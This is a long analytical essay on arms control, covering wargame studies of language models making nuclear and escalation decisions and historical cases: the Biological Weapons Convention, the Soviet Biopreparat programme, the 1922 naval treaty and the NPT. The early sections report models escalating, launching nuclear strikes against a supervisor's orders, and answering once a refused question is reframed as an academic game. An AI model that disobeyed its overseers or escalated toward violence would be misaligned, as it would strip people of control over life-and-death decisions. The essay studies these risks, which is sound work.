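Two earlier studies, both from 2024, started this line of research. In the first, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear moves were rare.

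The second study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security specialists, while most of this research has no comparison with human experts. In a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, the models were more aggressive than the specialists, and their choices shifted with the wording of the scenario. People sometimes escalate in wargames too. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Some groups had a cyber weapon that worked against their opponent's nuclear command system, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

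The models from 2024 are now obsolete, and results from newer models are mixed. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 study of 12 later models found similar risks, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove these risks.

The results of a larger test from August 2026 seem less escalatory. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country that the model advised, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

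GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games at King's. Part of the gap arises because the King's figure counts whole games, while the other counts single answers. King's games averaged about 16 turns, so a player with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap probably reflects the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

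Consistency may matter more than the average answer for software that advises people. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Most models also chose nuclear options more often for some countries than others. The average was 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a panel of experts would have been more consistent.

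Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same conflict over a fictional resource and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine engaged once the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. This makes it harder to know whether such experiments measure how a model would advise a government or how it plays games.

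### Would leaders hand over the decision?

A more basic objection is that no government would let a language model make a president's decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that armed forces have little to gain from doing so. AI helps most when they must repeatedly find and strike moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train on, and an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs. Political leaders also closely guard the decision to use nuclear weapons. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Several nuclear-armed states have also promised to keep people in control.

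This is a strong reason not to read the King's results as a forecast, but it is weaker evidence that governments will never want to delegate, because the Soviet Union partly did. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, monitored radiation, seismic and pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a bunker. A nuclear-armed government that watched Iran lose its supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war might find such a system appealing.

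Schwartz and Horowitz tested another motive for automating nuclear launch. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal, but a leader who has handed the decision to a machine may no longer be able to back down. They asked 117 British members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles. In one version, Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear response and kept the final decision. In another, a computer would launch nuclear weapons automatically.

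The MPs thought nuclear use was about equally likely in both versions (38.5% and 39.1%), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. In the first of two surveys of the British public, with 800 people, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points and that of an accident by about 13.

These results suggest that a reckless government could gain something from automation, though the advantage among MPs was modest. In the scenario, all participants read that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this, which would be a serious difficulty. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command as one way to remove the temptation to automate.

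The other reply to the objection is that AI can contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that software will give commanders a list of responses that leaves out the more imaginative ways to end a crisis. He also warns that conventional weapons with AI-assisted targeting could hit nuclear facilities and provoke retaliation. AI Frontiers agrees with much of this, and the second half of its article covers how arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could lead people into war. The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Games in which AI advises leaders are more relevant to crisis stability than those in which it plays the president.

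### Do officers trust the machine too much?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether people follow bad advice. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

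In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer that the algorithm recommended in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials.

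Rejecting a correct reading from a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

The cadet results are mildly reassuring about training, but they are not proof that training caused the difference, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds. The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning. Some American staff reportedly made that kind of error before the Minab school strike. A survey with no lives at stake is also weak evidence of how a tired crew would act in a real confrontation.

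### How machine speed could start a war

The argument about speed starts with Scharre, who worries that each side will automate to keep up with the other until events move too fast for their leaders to control. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have called this outcome a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Such a war could also be much harder to end.

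The pauses that let people notice mistakes disappear first. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had time to doubt the report. He suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and consider a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under 10 minutes.

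Signalling also becomes harder. The other side can interpret a captain's decision to turn a ship away as deliberate restraint, but the same turn may mean nothing if software made it.

Automated systems can react to each other. For example, a drone moves closer to a ship, the ship's defences switch on their targeting radar, and the drone's software classifies the radar as preparation for an attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls the feared result "flash wars", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes before the market recovered.

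Speed is dangerous when each system responds with more force than the other just used. Suppose each response takes five seconds and uses *k* times as much force as the move before it, and people need five minutes to understand what is happening and intervene. The systems make 60 responses in that time, so the last uses *k*⁶⁰ times as much force as the first move. If *k* is 1.1, the force has grown about 300-fold, but if *k* is 0.9, the incident has practically died out.

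Speed therefore magnifies whatever tendency the systems already have. An agreement could help by requiring milder automated responses or a delay before the systems escalate. Two rival navies would have to arrange such a pause themselves, because nobody can impose one on them the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Kimball proposes talks on similar safeguards for nuclear command systems, with automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use.

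There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the main experiment, a RAND wargame on how autonomous systems affect deterrence. The report's summary, as reproduced by the bookseller Bookbot, concludes that machine decision-making "can result in inadvertent escalation", partly because of its speed and partly because machines interpret events differently from people. A wargame can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios.

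### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a crisis under an agreement with the same crisis without one. The closest is a much simpler game in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In each round, models chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so attacking a passive opponent was the best result. Four models played 80 games under each of four conditions.

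| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| Same, but players can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Same as the first, but with three players | 81.3% |
| Same as the first, but players know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Most of the fall from 65% to 42.5% must have come before anyone had received a message, because nearly all the wars began in the first round and players could read each other's messages only from the second. Apparently, expecting to be able to talk was enough to change some opening moves. The messages bound nobody, as with weak political promises, but their timing makes the fall less clear evidence for such promises. The remaining wars were also more often one-sided, with one player attacking while the other held back, which is what critics of weak agreements fear. Chupilkin does not claim that the results carry over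 to real states.

A proper test would keep the forces, stakes and scoring the same and vary the agreement. In one condition, the players could talk but would have no agreed limit. In another, they would promise that their automated weapons would wait, say, ten minutes before returning fire, but they could not check whether the other side complied. A third would add inspections that caught cheating at a known rate, and further versions could give one side better terms or leave a third state out of the agreement. Researchers would also need a condition in which the weapons had the same delay but nobody had promised anything. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the agreement or the delay had prevented a war.

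The game would have to start in peacetime, when players decide what to build and whether to cheat. The kind of accidents Payne used would be useful because the same malfunction could occur in every condition. The main measures would be how often games ended in war, how often an accident led to retaliation, how much each side built beforehand, and what happened to a player that kept its promise while its rival cheated.

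Such a test would need about 76 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wars from 65% to 42.5% of games, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 55% to 45% would take about 390 per condition. Language models can play that many, but recruiting enough officials, whose decisions matter most, would be very hard.

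## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban that was secretly broken

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is close to a real-life test of what happens when one side secretly breaks an arms agreement. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme after signing it. If secret violations make a weak treaty worse than no treaty, the damage should be easy to find in this case.

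### A ban without inspectors

The convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). Members may not make or keep germs and toxins for use as weapons, or pass them to anyone else. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited using them in war. Medical research remains legal, so whether a flask of anthrax is lawful depends on how much it holds and what its owner plans to do with it. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

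The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and few governments thought inspections would find much, because the equipment is so ordinary. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that restrictions even on breweries were considered in early efforts at control, because brewing vessels can also be used to grow germs for weapons. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because American officials saw little military use for them, so the United States could accept a ban it had no means of checking.

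### How the Soviet programme grew

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from defectors and from interviews with its former scientists, many of them conducted by Raymond Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) traces the programme's expansion to a decision that Soviet leaders made between 1969 and 1971. By the late 1960s, he explains, the older programme had produced so little that the military considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, rescued it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly warned that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. In a possibly apocryphal remark that Zilinskas repeats, Ovchinnikov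 complained that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

The new programme worked largely through Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug maker. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. *Biological Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a figure of 25,000 to 32,000 employees, while other estimates reach about 60,000. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes rather than weapons. The scientists engineered more dangerous strains of known diseases, prepared the Marburg virus as a weapon and learned to mass-produce it. They may have made less progress in delivering these agents. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's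 book, the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for spreading germs from its large SS-18 missiles.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly challenged that story within a year, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

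Senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the programme's full size. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention and ordered the work to stop. That September, Russia promised to let American and British experts into its facilities, but it never opened the military institutes. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again said that all the work had been defensive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that parts of the programme survive.

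### Attempts to add verification

In the 1990s members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits could fail to catch a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also lists disputes over biodefence and export controls, so the failure was not only technical.

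Some evidence suggests that visits can work. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat sites and saw enough to conclude that the work there was offensive, despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. But a defector had already told them where to go and what to look for. Routine visits to sites that a government chose to declare would have been a much weaker test.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. That figure overstates how close they are. The group decides by consensus, Iran and Russia have raised objections, the United States has questioned wording about legally binding measures, and the agreed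 paragraphs bind nobody if the whole report fails. If adopted, the draft would set up another group to develop verification measures, but it would not create inspectors. The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026.

President Trump had raised hopes of something more ambitious in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to seize the political opening instead of picking over the details, although few were available. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the follow-up, a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. An American under secretary suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research,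 watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification measures in his closing remarks but did not connect them to AI, and the American speakers avoided a question about how to establish that such a system worked.

The more modest idea is reasonable. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that AI could analyse verification data much faster than people can. Software might compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and pick out sites where they do not match. But the Soviet Union kept its weapons work out of the public record and gave its factories a believable civilian purpose. Better analysis could have helped inspectors decide where to look, but they would still have needed permission to go inside.

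### Why germs are harder to limit than missiles

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, close inspection is more dangerous to the inspected country, because inspectors looking for one banned item will see many unrelated secrets.

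| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | A few tasks |
| Modern biotechnology | Rarely | Across medicine, farming and industry |
| AI software | Rarely | Increasingly across armed forces and the economy |
| Large AI data centres | They can see the building, but not what its chips are doing | Many users may share one site |

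Missiles became easier to control once their launch sites no longer looked like those of space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, and they agreed limits without inspectors.

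Biotechnology moved the other way, a change Vaynman and Volpe date to 1953, when molecular biology began to transform the field. They now place it in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, along with drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and modern space technology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find in that zone, and they count it as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance. That is a little too convenient, since either a missing treaty or a flawed one would confirm their theory. The convention does show that governments can agree to a ban in the dead zone if they are willing to go without verification.

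They expect AI to end up there as well. A program that sorts photographs of vehicles for an insurer may differ from one that picks out tanks only in its training data and settings, and the owner can copy or change it in minutes. Outsiders can observe more of the hardware. As Daley points out, training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a supply chain with few suppliers. But the same cluster might serve both university researchers and an intelligence agency. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on total computing more easily than a limit on military computing, which would require them to know the purpose of each job.

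The Soviet case shows the risk of relying too much on a programme's size to expose a violation. Biopreparat had dozens of sites and thousands of employees, yet it stayed largely hidden because its buildings had a plausible civilian use, as data centres also do.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like these, states may do better to restrict behaviour than possession. The Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of germ weapons without restricting research. Rules for how uncrewed ships behave near each other would do the same for military AI. Other states could see a violation, but only after it happened.

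### Did the treaty lull the honest side?

Critics can point to real harms. The Soviet programme ran for years while, in Leitenberg and Zilinskas's words, American intelligence on it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". The convention probably made the programme harder to detect, because Soviet officials classified it more strictly than their nuclear weapons when it was about to become illegal. American openness also helped the Soviet Union. The United States declassified many papers from its abandoned programme in the 1970s, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design described in them. Zilinskas believes that all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack.

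Most of these costs would probably have existed without a treaty. Nixon gave up American biological weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, without asking for anything in return. In terms of the game described at the start, the United States was not going to race with or without a treaty, so it would still have had no biological weapons while the Soviet Union employed thousands of people to work on them. The United States also stayed in the convention and did not rearm after the Soviet programme was discovered, which suggests that the treaty had not been holding it back.

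The Soviet Union also made its decision before signing the convention, so the convention's weak terms did not cause it. They may have helped the programme last. Being the only country with advanced germ weapons was more valuable than being one of several, and membership gave Moscow respectable cover. But Zilinskas notes that Moscow gave up deterrence by keeping the weapons secret. After the first defection, the treaty also gave the American and British governments grounds to demand an end to the programme, which would otherwise have been legal.

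The United States had a nuclear arsenal to fall back on, so its experience is a poorer guide to what weaker countries risked. A small state that disbanded its defences because it trusted the ban would have been in greater danger. Many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the intended target. China did not join the convention until 1984, so membership could not have given it false confidence during the programme's first decade.

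### The honest side could not prove it was honest

Critics usually object that unverified treaties let cheats escape. The Convention's lack of verification also made it easier for people inside the Soviet system to believe, or to claim, that the Americans were cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. At secret Soviet laboratories, the KGB told scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that they had to keep up.

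In the late 1960s American spies ran a disinformation campaign suggesting that the United States had a hidden biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". According to FAS, they think it may have strengthened Soviet suspicions after the real programme had closed.

Inspections might not have ended the Soviet effort. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers probably knew the truth, and that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win funding. Still, inspectors' reports from the United States would have given sceptical officials in Moscow evidence to challenge those claims. There were such sceptics, since part of the Soviet military had wanted to close the programme only a few years earlier.

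### Did the ban keep other states out?

The best argument for the convention is that it helped keep some countries from ever building these weapons. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says biological weapons spread less widely than many people feared and gives the treaty much of the credit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar claim in December 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Neither offers a way to separate the treaty's influence from other causes.

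Lewis's simpler explanation is that most governments gave up something they did not want. Germ weapons are easy to make but hard to use, he argues, because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own side. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, so he overstates the case when he says that nobody has used germ weapons outside two small incidents. Some governments pursued them despite their drawbacks and the convention. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

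Governments' efforts to hide their programmes suggest that biological weapons carried a stigma, because a state has no reason to hide a weapon that nobody objects to. But the stigma is older than the convention. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief Kliment Voroshilov announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer poison gas and germ warfare in kind. Zilinskas says that civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. The 1972 ban probably reinforced an existing taboo and made an open programme harder to sustain, but nobody can say how many states it stopped.

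In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) count the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements, despite violations. They define success as actual restraint by states. By that standard, the convention failed with the Soviet Union and was hardly needed for the United States, so its success depends mostly on restraint by other countries, for which the evidence is weakest.

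### What carries over to military AI

Wan and colleagues warn that military AI could follow the "BWC path", in which states sign treaties, reporting stays voluntary and nobody checks compliance. The biological case gives some reason to think that such a treaty can be better than none, but largely because the honest side gave up little by complying. Few governments see AI as a weapon they can do without. If the United States gave up the targeting software it used in Iran while a rival secretly kept its own, it would lose something its commanders rely on. The objection that states will cheat is therefore stronger against a broad ban on military AI than it was against the ban on biological weapons.

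It is weaker for uses that a government would avoid even without a treaty, such as letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons. A state that signs an unverified ban on such a use, as the United States did in 1972, gives up little if others cheat. But it should not expect to be believed. Nixon's government let journalists watch it destroy its stocks, and Soviet scientists still went to work assuming the Americans were lying. Deleting software in public would be even less convincing, because a government could keep another copy.

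## Two treaties that ranked the powers: the naval limits of 1922 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two twentieth-century treaties openly allowed some countries more arms than others, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which imposes the same obligations on every member. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative size of the five largest navies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other member promised never to have them. If agreements do harm by freezing an unequal order, the harm should be visible in these two cases.

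The suspicion behind this objection has a long history. Scharre and Lamberth note that people with political power tried to control the crossbow and early firearms because those weapons threatened the existing order. They also cite the legal scholar Sean Watts, who argues that such efforts rarely succeed.

### Five, five and three

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War and then began building battleships against one another. The naval historian John Maurer reports in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest) that Japan's naval budget grew more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of national spending. All three economies were in a slump, but the United States could best afford a race. President Warren Harding said privately that he would talk "sweetly and patiently" to the others, and that if they refused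 a deal, America would race.

In November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each country should scrap. The treaty that followed limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and aircraft carriers. Its text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), sets these totals:

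| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three totals are in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. With a few exceptions, all three stopped building capital ships for ten years.

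This partly changed the existing order. Britain had the world's largest navy but agreed to equality with the United States. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, Hughes's ratio gave Britain the worst deal of the three.

Japan wanted 70% of American strength and got 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. A 70% ratio would have made the American fleet 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just short of that threshold, while 60% made it 1.67 times as strong. In exchange for accepting 60%, Japan got a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. The American fleet would then have to fight far from any major base, and Maurer concludes that the bargain left Japan dominant in the western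 Pacific.

### Where the competition went

The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and navies treated that ceiling as the standard size. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control usually moves competition elsewhere instead of ending it. He cites Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, who found that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in these years and intended the ships to substitute for battleships.

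A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit these smaller ships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, did limit them and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Navies did substitute cruisers for battleships, but only partly, because a cruiser was much smaller and cheaper and the London treaty closed some of the gap left in 1922.

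Governments cheated on size more than on numbers. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons and battleships of more than 40,000, and lied about both. Japan's heavy cruisers were overweight too. The United States added 3,000 tons to each of two large carriers by calling the work reconstruction. Japan designed a carrier of under 10,000 tons because the treaty's definition of a carrier covered only ships above that weight. In 1935 France began a battleship that put the country over its allowance. When Britain complained, France pointed out that Britain had just made its own deal to let Germany rearm at sea.

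No inspectors measured these ships, but the system ended because Japan openly gave notice, not because of the cheating. Japan built its giant Yamato-class battleships in great secrecy, but they did not violate the treaty, which had expired before Japan laid down the first one in November 1937.

### How the ratio became a grievance

Two unrelated admirals named Katō led the opposing sides of the argument in Tokyo. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted the 60% ratio because he thought Japan would lose an unlimited race. He told colleagues that it suited Japan to keep the British and Americans "tied down" to the ratio. Katō Kanji, his chief naval adviser, thought accepting it was a humiliation and declared that war with America had begun that day. The minister died in 1923, and the adviser spent the next decade building a faction against the treaties.

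At the 1930 London conference, Japan secured 69.75% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The historian Roger Dingman wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. An ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi six weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound. The adviser's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

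The navy also tried to sway public opinion. *Return to great power competition* (2022) describes a publicity campaign that began with friendly journalists arguing for each faction and grew, from mid-1933, into a stream of official booklets. It didn't help that American codebreakers had read Japan's cables in 1921 and knew the lowest limit Tokyo would accept. One of them revealed this ten years later in a book that sold well in Japan.

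Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would withdraw from the 1922 naval treaty, and the withdrawal took effect two years later. Ambassador Saito, who delivered the notice, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end "the ratio system". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), expressed regret but accepted that any country may decline to renew a treaty. At a final conference in London, Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. They refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936.

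This is good evidence that an unequal treaty can provoke opposition to itself, but weaker evidence that inequality caused the break with the West. The Japanese army invaded Manchuria in 1931 for reasons that had little to do with battleships, and Japan would have had the smaller navy with or without a treaty. The treaty added a ratio that Japanese governments had to sign and defend in public. Dingman writes that years of bargaining had turned navies into "measuring sticks of safety and status", and a country that sees its fleet that way will not accept 60% just because it is a good deal.

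### Did the limits delay a race or weaken the countries that kept them?

Historians have disagreed about this ever since. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a popular history of the American navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless. But Japanese historians after the war tended to think that Japan had prospered while the limits lasted and might have avoided disaster by keeping them. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) summarises the naval historian John Jordan's argument that the 1922 treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well. Dingman reports that present-day historians agree the treaty reduced spending and improved relations for a while, but did not end professional rivalry between navies.

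Costlow makes the sceptical case that the 1922 naval treaty formalised cuts that were coming anyway. The British government had told its forces in 1919 to assume no major war for ten years, Congress wanted to cut spending, and Katō Tomosaburō had privately concluded that Japan could not afford the fleet he had planned. Costlow also argues that the treaty later discouraged Britain and the United States from rearming, because legislators expected further agreements and did not want to pay for ships they might have to scrap. By 1941 Japan had a temporary advantage. That September, the Japanese government warned in a paper that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was a reason to attack soon.

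These two claims are hard to reconcile. If governments would have cut their navies without a treaty, the treaty cannot explain much of their weakness. Costlow could answer that the treaty mattered little in 1922 but a lot by 1934. That answer has some merit, but the United States often failed to build even the ships the treaty allowed. In the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers and funded two. The United States also lost little by freezing its Pacific bases, since Maurer thinks Hughes was right to expect that Congress would not have paid for them. Even in 1939, with the treaty gone and Japan at war in China, Congress refused to pay for improvements to Guam's harbour, which supports his view.

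The evidence better supports the view that the treaty postponed an expensive battleship race by more than a decade. Tight budgets alone would have slowed the race, but three governments that distrusted one another would hardly have scrapped a total of 70 ships without an agreement. The harm came mostly in the mid-1930s, when Britain and the United States rearmed slowly after Japan had said it was leaving. Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, calls it a serious blunder to try to perpetuate the system after conditions had changed so much. This supports the worry that negotiations can make honest governments slow to react, though in this case Japan had given two years' notice.

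The effect on crisis stability was bad in the end, which fits Jervis's point that a state expecting to decline may attack for a slight advantage. But Japan expected to decline because the United States was rearming. In July 1940 a single American law authorised 18 aircraft carriers, three times as many as Japan used at Pearl Harbor. An earlier American build-up might have deterred Japan, or it might have made Japan fear decline sooner.

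### The nuclear bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to show that they are not diverting material from power stations or laboratories. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five, in Article VI, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

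The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members made it permanent in 1995. It has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel and India, which had exploded a device the year before. There are nine today. South Africa secretly built six weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

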